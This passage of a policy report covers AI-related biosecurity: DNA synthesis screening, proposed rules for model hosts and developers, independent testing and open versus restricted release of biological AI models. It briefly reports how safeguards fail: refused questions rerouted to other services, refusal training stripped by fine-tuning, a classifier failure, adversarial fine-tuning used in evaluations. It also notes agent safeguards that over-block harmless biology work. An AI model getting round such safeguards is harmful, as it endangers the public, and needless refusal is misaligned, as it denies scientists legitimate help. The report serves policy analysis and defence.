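A cynic would say that the executives support screening because the rule binds somebody else. Suppliers would pay for the checks and face the lawsuits, while developers would get credit for supporting safety. Developers would also gain if screening worked, because a dangerous answer from a chatbot would then be less likely to lead to a disaster and to demands for stricter AI laws. AI tools are one reason that suppliers have to keep improving their screening, so a developer that supports screening but opposes every duty on itself is asking another industry to deal with a risk that its own products increase.

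That criticism is partly fair, but it does not explain why the leaders of DNA suppliers, whose companies would have to screen orders, signed. They did so because they already pay for screening and want their competitors to pay too. The idea is also much older than today's AI companies. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, proposed screening all orders in 2004, and a federal advisory board recommended common standards and a funding condition in 2006.

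Some developers have also accepted duties of their own, at least in their public proposals. The Congressional Research Service notes that, in the same month as the letter, Anthropic proposed that developers of frontier models should test them for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. Anthropic later circulated a weaker bill in Congress, which is a reason to judge the company by the legislation it lobbies for. Scientists at Microsoft worked with suppliers on the study that found AI-designed proteins could get through existing screening. Epstein and colleagues report that the team's revised software flagged 97 per cent of the dangerous designs.

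Congress should therefore treat the letter as good evidence that screening is practical, but not as evidence that it is sufficient. AI developers had good reason to sign it even if they would resist a law on models. Their self-interest would be a serious objection if legislators gave up such a law in exchange for a screening requirement, but S. 3741 does not include that trade.

### Objections to relying on screening

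The most serious technical problem is that screening mostly works by comparing orders with sequences already known to be dangerous. In 2010 the US National Academies found that scientists could not reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Officials therefore based early guidance on lists of regulated pathogens and toxins. Suppliers can predict what a list covers, but a new design may have a dangerous function without closely resembling anything on it.

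Critics have also tested how well suppliers screen for known threats. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to fill disguised orders related to the 1918 influenza virus. The industry consortium called the study misleading, saying that the suppliers knew the orders came from well-known MIT laboratories and that its members had done their checks correctly. The reply is partly fair, since checking the customer is half of screening. But someone who orders through a reputable university may still be dishonest, so the result is still worrying.

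Better tests could reduce both problems. NIST has been developing ways to measure what a screening system can detect, and Hopkins argues that standards based on a sequence's function would be harder to evade than a fixed list. S. 3741 would have NIST study models that predict what a new sequence does. Biological AI models may therefore help suppliers as well as make their work harder. None of these methods is yet good enough to replace lists.

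Recent progress in biology has made even committed supporters of screening less confident in it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), by Joshua Monrad and colleagues at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, welcomes NSTM-6 as a big step. But they conclude from advances over the previous six months that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless suppliers update them. They are funding work on shorter sequences and better software, and say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being effective. Esvelt also thinks NSTM-6's 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a gap.

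Older benchtop synthesisers are another weakness. NSTM-6's strict requirements apply to new machines, but laboratories already own many that will make whatever sequence the user enters. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but doesn't require it, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out in the interviews that 王 summarises. S. 3741 also puts its duties on companies that make or sell the equipment, so it would do little about machines already sold. According to Monrad and colleagues, apparently nobody works full-time on securing these devices.

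A lack of funding at NIST could delay the whole system. The agency has less than a year to write standards, verify screening systems and set up testing, and NSTM-6 makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but told Science it was uncertain whether the money would arrive. If NIST is late, suppliers cannot become certified on time, and the government would presumably have to postpone the rule or leave grantees with no certified supplier to buy from.

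Congress has offered little help. The *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the version of H.R. 3029 that went to the House floor, authorises $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031. This would come out of sums already authorised for NIST's laboratories, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

Suppliers have also worried for years about the cost of screening itself. Synthetic DNA keeps getting cheaper, but the cost of having an expert review a suspicious match isn't falling. In comments to the government in 2020, suppliers said screening was taking up a growing share of their costs. NSTM-6 will also create extra work for universities, and Esvelt expects much of it to fall on their biosafety officers.

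Large firms can absorb these costs more easily, so Hopkins sees a risk that regulation will protect them from smaller competitors. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), argues the opposite, that uniform standards prevent regulatory capture. The outcome will probably depend on what the rules require. A small supplier can use free software or hire a screening company, but it would struggle if it had to employ its own team of virologists. S. 3741 is meant to limit the burden by allowing faster review for universities with good records and exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks.

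Some biologists doubt that screening deserves so much attention. Epstein and colleagues describe the view that screening is mostly for show, because universities already supervise the scientists who buy most of the DNA. Gronvall supports screening but stresses that people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. She would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

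Those are good reasons not to spend everything on screening, but weak reasons to leave it voluntary, since the main costs are modest and many suppliers already bear them. Even if screening misses some orders, it can deter others, because a person who expects to be identified, questioned and perhaps reported to the FBI may decide not to place one.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union may get a universal screening rule before the United States does. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen orders and customers, and would require checks on buyers of benchtop synthesisers. These duties would apply regardless of who funds the research, so the same rule would cover sales to start-ups and universities.

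National authorities would enforce the European rule by auditing suppliers according to risk. Enforcement could be uneven across the 27 countries, and a supplier might notice which authorities audit least. Fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, so a supplier with revenue of €200 million could pay up to €10 million, compared with a maximum of $750,000 in damages under S. 3741. Hopkins expects the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

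Britain published screening guidance on 8 October 2024. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify the identity of every customer and ask for updated details every 18 months. Suppliers and customers should both keep records of sequences of concern for at least three years, and customers should declare such sequences when they order them. The guidance is similar to the American guidance of 2023.

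The British guidance is voluntary, and the government has not tied research grants to it as the US government has. A British university could buy from a supplier that does not screen orders without losing public money, and a private company would face no penalty for doing so. Both would still have to follow Britain's rules on genetically modified organisms once they put the DNA into a microbe. But those rules rely on laboratories to notify the authorities themselves, which someone with bad intentions would be unlikely to do.

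Suppliers sell across borders, so the rules in the strictest large market may influence the others. American customers buy roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and Hopkins estimates that a rule covering everyone who sells to them could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. China has no national screening policy, but BGI and Tsingke, two of its large suppliers, take part in the industry consortium and say they screen. Certification under NSTM-6 would also give foreign suppliers that sell to American universities a reason to submit to outside tests.

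## Plans for dividing duties among governments, universities, developers and suppliers

DNA suppliers see a design only when somebody orders it. By then, an AI developer, a model host and often a university have each had a chance to notice a problem. Researchers, think tanks and one AI company have published plans for sharing the work of preventing misuse among these organisations, and most of the plans date from 2026. Several include checks on who uses the riskiest models, but they differ on who should carry out the work, who should pay and whether Congress has to act first.

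### The first call for national rules

*AI and biosecurity* (2024), a *Science* article by Doni Bloomfield and colleagues, set out the case for national rules on biological AI models. They pointed out that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary promises to protect people in medical experiments or to handle live Ebola virus safely. They expected voluntary checks on models to fall short too, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers often know little about biosecurity, and there was no standard way to assess the risk. TIME reported that they did not think the models then available added substantially to biological risk. They wanted rules early because the ingredients for much more dangerous models might already exist.

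They also wanted government rules to cover high-risk models "whether or not they were developed with federal funding assistance", as quoted in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024). Private companies do much of this work. The two main biosecurity policies the White House issued in 2026 still depend on federal money, so that part of the demand remains unmet.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected in the same Axios article that researchers needed to understand what the models could do before anyone regulated them. This is a stronger objection to banning a model than to checking who uses it, because a host can verify a customer without knowing exactly how dangerous the model is, although someone still has to decide which models are risky enough to need the check.

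### One researcher's application

*Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) sets out a three-tier plan modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. A sequence alone is an unreliable guide to danger, so under the plan the host of a protein-design model would check the user as well as the output. The user might be, for example, a university virologist developing an influenza vaccine.

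In the first tier, the virologist applies through the university instead of directly to the host. The university confirms the virologist's identity, job and purpose. It also checks government lists, such as the Treasury's list of people under sanctions and the Commerce Department's list of restricted organisations. If it finds no problems, it vouches for the virologist.

The host then must decide whether to trust the university. It might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research that is already under oversight, or a good record with earlier applicants. It would ask for little of this for access to a small protein model, but it might limit a model that can write whole genomes to institutions with strong oversight.

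In the second tier, software compares the model's output with known pathogens and harmful functions. The virologist's designs resemble influenza proteins, so the software flags them and the host may hold them for review. The reviewer sees that the declared purpose is an influenza vaccine and releases the designs. If the virologist had declared a study of mitochondrial genomes, the same designs would have led to a more serious inquiry.

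The third tier covers behaviour over time. Repeated flags, unusual patterns of access or work that drifts away from the vaccine would eventually trigger a review. A person has to decide whether to suspend the account, ideally after consulting the university, which knows more about the virologist's research.

If the virologist turned out to be lying, the host would close the account and could add the violation to a list that other hosts use. A university that repeatedly vouched for such people could lose access for all its scientists, which is the main penalty. Feldman and colleagues say that the university accepts responsibility for its vetting, but they do not address whether a victim could sue it. The university would pay for vetting and the host for monitoring. No new law is necessary, because hosts can put the rules in their terms of service.

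The law requires banks to check their customers, so a bank cannot lawfully win business by skipping the checks, but a model host could do so under a voluntary version. Shared exclusion lists would help only among the hosts that used them, and the covert service that Anthropic described in September already took questions elsewhere when they were refused.

The federal options in the plan would deal with this better. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other funders could make the checks a condition of grants, as the White House has done for DNA purchases. For the riskiest models, the government could vet individual researchers itself. Under the Select Agent Program, which works in a similar way, the Justice Department assesses people who want access to listed pathogens, and the laboratory controls access from day to day. Feldman and colleagues consider federal vetting the hardest option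 because it would need its own staff and money.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, focuses on how much checking each model needs. It has four levels of risk, each with its own checks on the user, the institution and the project. The checks also depend on whether the user sends requests to a hosted model or receives a full copy. The two plans would fit together well, since this one helps a host decide how strict to be and the other gives it someone to do the vetting.

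### Duties for every step

Chan and colleagues assign duties to eight kinds of organisation, each at the step it controls. Developers would test models and decide how widely to release them, while cloud companies would enforce access limits and watch for misuse. DNA suppliers would check orders and customers, and makers of benchtop synthesisers would build screening into the machines. Automated laboratories would keep records and require a person to approve safety-critical steps. Funders would ask for a biosecurity review before paying. Regulators would set minimum standards and verify compliance, and public-health agencies would prepare to detect and respond to outbreaks.

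Chan and colleagues spread the duties this widely because risk depends on which capabilities a user can combine. They rank protein design as a moderate risk by itself, but a higher one when the user can also obtain DNA or run experiments automatically. A host may see only the design, a supplier only the order and a laboratory only the experiment. They therefore want logs at each step, incident reports and ways for DNA suppliers to compare suspicious orders.

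Their scheme does not settle who pays or who is liable, so it falls short of a working design. They also found no binding system for verifying checks on DNA orders or on access to models. The White House's November policy has begun to change that for DNA that federal grantees buy. A legislator could still use the scheme to see which parties a bill leaves out. S. 3741, for example, places no duties on model hosts or automated laboratories.

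### Paying for security as part of research

Security rules often take up scientists' time without benefiting them. Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, want funders to choose projects that solve a problem scientists already have and build in security from the start. Such projects would limit access only where the risk justifies it and bring scientists and security specialists together early.

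One proposal is a standard record for AI-generated designs, showing which version of a model produced the design, who used the model and what they entered. A detergent company could use the record to reproduce an enzyme that worked, a DNA supplier could use it to assess an order, and investigators could use it to trace a harmful design. Low-risk tools would need only minimal records.

Someone with bad intentions could delete the record, so a supplier would have to treat a missing record as a reason to ask questions. This would be practical only once most honest customers provided one.

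Better tests of biological AI models would also serve both purposes, since scientists want to know which tool works best. An attacker could use the same results to choose a tool, so Aveggio and colleagues propose publishing general scores and restricting the sensitive ones to vetted people. They also propose sharing some biological data in tiers.

Funders would pay for these duties by treating biosecurity staff, computing and supplies as ordinary grant costs. They could also make security features a condition of funding, which would not require a new law. NTI wants Congress to reserve at least 1 to 2 per cent of federal biotechnology investment for innovation in biosecurity and biosafety. If Congress invested the $15 billion over five years that a national commission has recommended, 1 to 2 per cent would be $150 million to $300 million.

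This approach works best when scientists and security specialists want the same thing. It helps much less when safety requires a developer to withhold a model, or when a company does not need a grant.

### The Belfer Center's duties and rewards

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose making safety a legal duty and rewarding companies that do more than the minimum. Congress would give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, the power to decide which models the rules cover, set risk thresholds, test models and review how developers govern themselves. Developers would have to test covered models for biological misuse before release, keep the results and test again after major updates. CAISI could fine companies that failed to comply.

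The plan would close two gaps in the state laws. CAISI could regulate a model below the general computing limit if it had dangerous biological abilities or was trained on biological data, so a model like Evo 2 would not be exempt because of its size. Developers, cloud companies and research institutions would also have to report material failures of biological safeguards, even if nobody was hurt. Under that rule, Anthropic would probably have had to report its classifier failure.

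Companies would have to meet basic safety requirements to receive federal contracts, grants or computing credits. Those that went further, for example by hiring independent auditors, could get tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits. At present, a company that pays for safeguards has higher costs than competitors that don't. The government could impose purchasing conditions under existing powers, but Congress would have to approve the tax credits and CAISI's new authority.

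Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also propose a shared government platform for hosting biological AI models. A small research group could put its model on the platform, which would verify users and monitor their activity. This may be their most useful idea for universities, which seldom have the money or staff to build such a system for each model.

The plans are less settled on liability, with options ranging from ordinary negligence to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. One argument for strict liability compares an unpredictable AI system to a wild animal, whose keeper may have to pay for injuries even if they trained it well. Congress would have to choose between strict liability and protection from lawsuits for a company that tested its model properly and still contributed to a disaster.

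### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's June 2026 legislative framework would cover fewer developers. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but the Boston protein company and most university groups would still be exempt.

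Each covered company would publish and follow a safety framework, name the executive responsible for it and certify its compliance every year. It would publish a report on its models' risks at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days, including any theft of a model's weights, even if no one was injured. A classifier failure would not count as an incident unless it led to harm, so Anthropic's own classifier failure would probably have been disclosed only in a risk report, as it was.

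Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduces the framework, calls for government authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases. Under the framework, an agency could act if a company skipped a required report, gave its evaluator too little access, or released a model that the company or its evaluator found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Penalties would range from fines to a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

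To prevent abuse, Congress could make the agency go to court and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second restriction would be a serious weakness in biology, because government scientists might know from classified information that a model was dangerous but could do nothing if the company and its evaluator both disagreed. Anthropic presents that restriction as optional, so Congress could leave it out.

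Anthropic's framework is stricter on liability than might be expected from a developer. Complying with the federal rules would not by itself protect a company from lawsuits under state law, and Congress would override state AI laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Anthropic's later draft bill was weaker than the framework.

Developers would pay to comply, while governments would pay for much of a separate programme to prepare society for attacks. The programme would include enforceable standards for privately funded laboratories, better outbreak detection and stocks of protective equipment. It would also give AI and biotechnology companies legal protection when they share information about threats with each other and the government.

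### Independent tests

These plans rely on competent outsiders to test models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that access now varies between developers, companies often decide what testers may examine, and no rule requires companies to act on the results.

Anthropic's framework has the most specific terms for access. Within six months of the law's enactment, a covered developer would have to start regularly engaging an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and get reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review of the report, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions. It would have to keep trade secrets and national security information confidential, but could criticise the company's conduct during the review.

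SecureBio proposes that the government require an independent test of the biological abilities of any model it buys or deploys. A large developer with federal customers would have a good reason to agree to the test. The rule would do little about a biological model that a university gives away and no agency uses.

SecureBio also wants legal protection for developers that submit models for testing and fix the problems testers find. Suppose an evaluator finds that a chatbot gives useful help with a dangerous virus, and its developer strengthens the safeguards. If someone later misuses the chatbot, a victim's lawyer could use the evaluator's report against the company. Legal protection would make it less legally risky for a company to look for problems.

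A company could pass a narrow test, make a small repair and escape responsibility for everything else. A sensible compromise would protect a developer from liability only for the specific danger it had tested for and fixed, and would remove the protection if it had concealed a result. Some victims would still lose compensation that a court might otherwise have awarded, so Congress would need to consider how else to pay them.

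Any such protection would need standard tests, because companies could otherwise choose the easiest test. SecureBio gives the example of BioTIER, which measures whether a model refuses dangerous biological requests while still answering harmless ones. Virginia is studying a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check AI systems against safety benchmarks and award a seal of approval.

Much of this system has yet to be built. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of a parallel proposal from OpenAI, which specified how to override state laws in far more detail than how to measure risk or who would assess it. Anthropic concedes that no mature system of independent evaluators exists.

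Government testers need more resources too. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI lead tests of advanced biological AI models, including non-commercial ones, but warns that proposed budget cuts threatened the centre. NTI asks for at least $8 million a year for CAISI's work on AI and biology. $8 million would pay for about four laboratory trials a year at METR's estimate of $1.9 million each, leaving almost nothing for standards or other tests.

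### One agency or several

NTI recommended in September 2025 that Congress create a national agency for bioscience and biotechnology governance. The agency would develop biosecurity policy for human, animal and plant health and close gaps in the oversight of dual-use research. CAISI would remain separate and coordinate with it on AI.

A university biosafety officer might welcome a single biosecurity agency. One project can now involve the Select Agent Program, a funding review, the rules on buying DNA and an export licence from the Commerce Department. A single agency could make these procedures more consistent, and Congress could give it authority over private laboratories that funding conditions don't cover.

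However, a new agency would take years to build, and the departments and congressional committees that now share responsibility for the subject would probably resist giving it up. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would instead start with CAISI, which already exists, and have it work with a proposed National Institute of Bioresilience. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) includes a smaller request, that each country name one institution as its official contact on AI and biology. Organisations from the United States, China, Russia and India endorsed the recommendations, but not on behalf of their governments.

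Giving CAISI legal powers looks more realistic in the short term, because the main AI bills in Congress already put the Commerce Department in charge. But this would not by itself create a regulator for privately funded biology, and that gap is the best argument for NTI's agency.

### The plans compared

| Plan | Who acts | What information they share | Who pays | Who is liable | New law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
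| Know-your-customer checks (Feldman and colleagues) | Institutions vouch; hosts screen and monitor | Identity, purpose, warnings and violations | Institutions and hosts; small firms may pay a vetting body | Loss of access; legal liability not settled | No; federal versions optional |
| Duties by control point (Chan and colleagues) | Eight kinds of organisation | Logs, incident reports and suspicious DNA orders | Not settled | Not settled | Yes, for universal binding standards |
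| Joint funding (Aveggio and colleagues) | Funders, institutions and tool developers | Records of designs; test results shared by risk | Mainly funders | Not settled | No, for grant conditions |
| Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall and colleagues) | CAISI, developers, cloud companies and research institutions | Test results and incident reports | Developers and government | Fines; several options for lawsuits | Yes, except for some purchasing and funding conditions |
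| June framework (Anthropic) | Large developers, evaluators and an agency | Risk reports, test results and incidents | Developers; possibly a pooled fund for evaluators | Fines; no automatic protection from state lawsuits | Yes |
| Independent tests (SecureBio) | Developers, evaluators and government buyers | Standard test results | Not settled | Protection for developers that test and fix | Yes, for liability protection |
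| National agency (NTI) | A new agency, working with CAISI | Biosecurity policy and advice on AI | Federal government | Not settled | Yes |

### What organisations have already tried

Several companies that host AI models already check users. Google DeepMind offers a hosted version of AlphaFold 3 to the public and gives fuller access to people who can show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model it announced in May 2026, to vetted biodefence organisations and the US and allied governments. Anthropic verifies life scientists before relaxing its safeguards for them. These programmes show that access checks are practical without a new law, but each company uses its own criteria.

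The NIH has experience with a similar system for human genetic data. A committee must approve access to the more sensitive data, and researchers can use the most sensitive data only in a secure cloud environment. Outside organisations also test some AI models before release, on terms the developers accept. The complete three-tier plan, liability protection for tested models and NTI's new agency are still proposals.

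### Problems the plans would face

The know-your-customer plan would make it hard for people without an institution to get access. A university could sponsor an independent researcher or a start-up, but it would gain little and could damage its own access if the person misused the model. Many universities would probably refuse. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal as another sign of risk, which seems unfair when the university may only be protecting itself. They see little reason for unaffiliated people to use tools that could design pandemic agents. That is reasonable for the most dangerous models, but not for a tool that designs laundry enzymes. NTI limits the problem by reserving checks for models that add to biosecurity risk, and its *AIxBio* lists fair access as one of its framework's two principles.

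An employer's approval does not rule out misuse either. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's September misuse cases might have passed an institution's checks. Feldman and colleagues accept that a well-funded state could set up a front institution, and that no access system fully stops an insider.

Monitoring also threatens privacy. A company's designs may be trade secrets, and a host that keeps months of records could learn a lot about unpublished research. A shared exclusion list is more worrying, because one host's mistake could block a scientist's access everywhere. Feldman and colleagues would list only specific violations, such as proven misrepresentation, but they leave appeals to each host. Any law that supported such a list should guarantee notice and a prompt appeal.

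Foreign scientists would face extra obstacles because American universities can much more easily show some of the suggested signs of a trustworthy institution, such as US federal funding. A crude ban on foreign users would be worse. The June order against foreign users of Fable 5 reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and everyone lost access. National contact points like those INHR proposes could help hosts verify foreign institutions if the governments involved trusted one another.

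All these plans involve conflicts of interest. A university may hesitate to reject a scientist who brings in large grants, and an evaluator may be lenient with a developer that pays it. Anthropic suggests a common fund for evaluators, public ratings of their work and random assignment in important cases. Random assignment is probably the strongest of these, because a developer could not choose a lenient evaluator.

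The plans also come from interested parties. SecureBio tests models for developers and would benefit from a rule requiring such tests. Anthropic called its own framework "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker to date" when it announced a political donation. Some of the plans also share contributors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Sarah Carter co-wrote both the NTI access framework and the paper on joint funding, and Beth Cameron contributed to that paper and the Belfer Center report.

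Small laboratories would struggle with the cost. A large university can have its biosafety office handle model access, but a five-person company may have no such office and would have to pay someone to vouch for it. The Belfer Center's shared platform could cut much of the expense for groups that develop models. For groups that only use models, funders could pay for vetting, or several small firms could share one sponsor.

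Some duties would be hard to enforce. For example, inspectors would need to check a laboratory's records to enforce a rule that a person must approve risky steps in automated experiments, but US biosecurity law gives nobody a general right to inspect private laboratories. Developers might use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, to show that a private model achieved a stated result on a particular test without revealing the model. But Chan and colleagues note that these proofs cannot show that the model has no dangerous abilities, and that they still require a lot of computation for large models.

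A host cannot check the users of downloaded copies of a model, so Feldman and colleagues limit their plan to models that stay on the servers of the developer or a trusted third party.

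## Open release or restricted access

Many scientists want developers to publish their models' weights, because scientists cannot fully test or adapt a model that they can use only through a website. Once the weights are published, however, developers cannot control who uses them. No US law specifically stops a developer from publishing a biological AI model, so a company or university research group usually makes the decision.

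A developer can also share some parts of a model and withhold others, for example by publishing the code but not the weights or the training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes openness as a spectrum on which a developer can move towards more openness at any time but can never move back.

### The AlphaFold 3 dispute

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in Nature in May 2024. The model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules, which makes it valuable for designing medicines. DeepMind had published the code of the previous version, and scientists around the world had built on it, but the AlphaFold 3 paper described the method without providing working code or model weights. Scientists could use a free website, but it limited daily predictions, covered few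 drug-like molecules and barred commercial use.

More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, arguing that nobody could properly check the paper's claims without the code, which Nature normally requires authors to share. One of the paper's reviewers said he had asked for the code and never received it. Nature's editors replied that their policy allows exceptions, and they mentioned biosecurity among the factors they consider.

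DeepMind had consulted more than 50 outside experts about the model's risks and benefits, but it also had a commercial motive. One of its executives told Nature that the company had to protect Isomorphic's ability to develop drugs. Within days of the protest, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use, and it did in November 2024. It gave the weights only to academic scientists who applied and agreed to non-commercial terms.

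By then other groups had nearly caught up. The same month, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a similarly accurate model that anyone could download and use commercially. DeepMind's restrictions had therefore kept this ability from becoming widely available for about six months.

The critics were mostly right about this case. Scientists were unable to test the model for half a year, and the public gained little security, because designing a pathogen takes much more than predicting a structure. The dispute is less relevant to models with more dangerous abilities, but it does show that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company is protecting the public or its business. That is a good reason to ask for a written justification when a developer cites biosecurity.

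### How many biological tools are open

AlphaFold 3 was unusual in having any restrictions. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the survey of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools mentioned at the start. Zakaria's January 2026 RAND presentation, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, gives a total of 1,131.

The researchers assessed 57 of the most advanced tools in detail. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of them received the highest rating of concern, "Red", and another 15 were rated "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case follow-up. Chan and colleagues report that 82.5 per cent of the 57 had at least one open component, and that 61.5 per cent of the tools rated potentially dangerous were fully open, which works out to only eight of the 13 "Red" tools.

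The rating combined what a tool could do with how mature and available it was, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red. This may explain part of the 61.5 per cent. More usefully, the survey found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and its accessibility, so developers were apparently not holding back the tools with the most worrying abilities.

Safeguards are also rare. The estimate cited at the start, that under 3 per cent of biological models had any, comes from Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025). Epoch AI's later and larger count, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. It found documented safeguards for 3.2 per cent of them, but over half of the models with safeguards were large general-purpose models. Among the other models, the share was 1.4 per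 cent.

In the larger count, about 23 per cent of models had open weights and 58 per cent had open code for running the model. RAND's figure of 82.5 per cent is not comparable because it covers a hand-picked group of advanced tools and counts any open component. Epoch's researchers used AI to extract most of the data, then checked by hand every model for which they reported a safeguard. They may have missed some safeguards, but they are unlikely to have reported many that do not exist.

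A low percentage of models with safeguards is not alarming by itself, because many models don't need them. One that predicts whether a laundry enzyme will survive a cold wash is an example, and nearly half of the models Epoch reviewed design proteins or small molecules, mostly for ordinary purposes. The important figure is how many of the few dangerous tools have safeguards, but Epoch releases its details on safeguards only on request. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about the proprietary ones that drug companies already keep to themselves.

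### The case for openness

Scientists' strongest argument for open release is that they build on each other's models. Epoch found that 253 of the 1,196 models in its data were adaptations of an existing one, and that 58 of those started from ESM-2, a protein model that Meta published. A website that only returns predictions would not have allowed most of that work. People who favour restriction can reply that it would apply to a small number of models, probably not including ESM-2.

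Open release also helps people whom hosted services serve badly. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone. Researchers interviewed for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggested that the safeguards on AI companies' agents often block harmless biology work. Verification programmes for scientists are the usual remedy, but they help only the people a company agrees to verify.

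Defenders use these models as well. Chan and colleagues describe how scientists used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let defenders respond faster and depend less on a few companies, but that this lowers the overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers gain new abilities. That condition is harder to meet in biology than in computer security, because a software company can send out a fix overnight, while a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it.

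One argument for open release is that more people can examine a model and find its faults. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this case in July 2024. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open as its models became more capable. Outside researchers can in principle do much of this work on a closed model if the developer gives them full access, but today they usually get access on the developer's terms. As Tse and colleagues acknowledge, weights alone don't allow a full check either, because reproducing the training also requires the data and code.

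Finally, governments see open models as a way to win customers and influence. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models, partly because businesses and scientists around the world might adopt them as a standard. This is a good reason to publish capable general-purpose models, but a much weaker reason to publish a specialised model of human viruses, which few businesses need.

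### The case for restriction

Many of the biosecurity researchers in earlier sections, including Doni Bloomfield and Jassi Pannu, want restrictions on the riskiest models. Supporters of restrictions argue first that nobody can recall a published model. If scientists discover a dangerous ability a year after release, a company that hosts the model can add a filter or switch it off the same day, but a university that published the weights can only ask people to delete their copies. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that AI agents may soon run many specialised biological tools for their users, which would make open tools without safeguards useful to people who could not operate them alone.

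Their second argument is that users can remove an open model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues find that refusal training and "unlearning" often fail after a small amount of further training. Running and retraining the largest models still takes skill and expensive hardware, which keeps most people from doing it. But one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download.

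Open release also removes the classifiers, account checks and usage records that AI companies rely on most. Tse and colleagues therefore conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. One of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), publishes its own models' weights and has a commercial interest in openness. The conclusion runs against that interest, which makes it somewhat more credible.

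The third argument is that one rare misuse could outweigh a great deal of good. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* describes an exercise in which senior leaders responded to a fictional pandemic. In the scenario, extremists used AI to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. The exercise is useful for planning but isn't evidence of how likely such an attack is. Sceptics reply that physical work remains the obstacle, and the trials with novices give this view some support. However, those trials tested chatbots, so they provide little evidence of what a trained team could do with an open design tool.

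Restriction also has a practical weakness, because it may only delay the spread of a tool's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general-purpose AI may become able to approximate some restricted tools from public papers, data and software. A delay may still be worthwhile if suppliers use it to improve their screening.

### Marginal risk

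Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a model with. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with the internet, textbooks and other models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing it in a 2024 paper on open models. An assessor identifies a specific threat, works out how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and then asks what the open model changes. The paper found that most studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency applied the same idea in advising against restricting open weights at that time and proposing to monitor them instead.

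OpenAI applied the idea before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers first trained the larger model to be as harmful as they could make it, since an attacker might do the same. They compared the altered version with o3, an OpenAI model available only as a hosted service, and with other companies' open models. The altered version performed worse than o3. It was at most slightly better at biology than the open models already available, so OpenAI decided that release would add little risk. Reflection followed similar reasoning when it compared its Beam model with Kimi K3.

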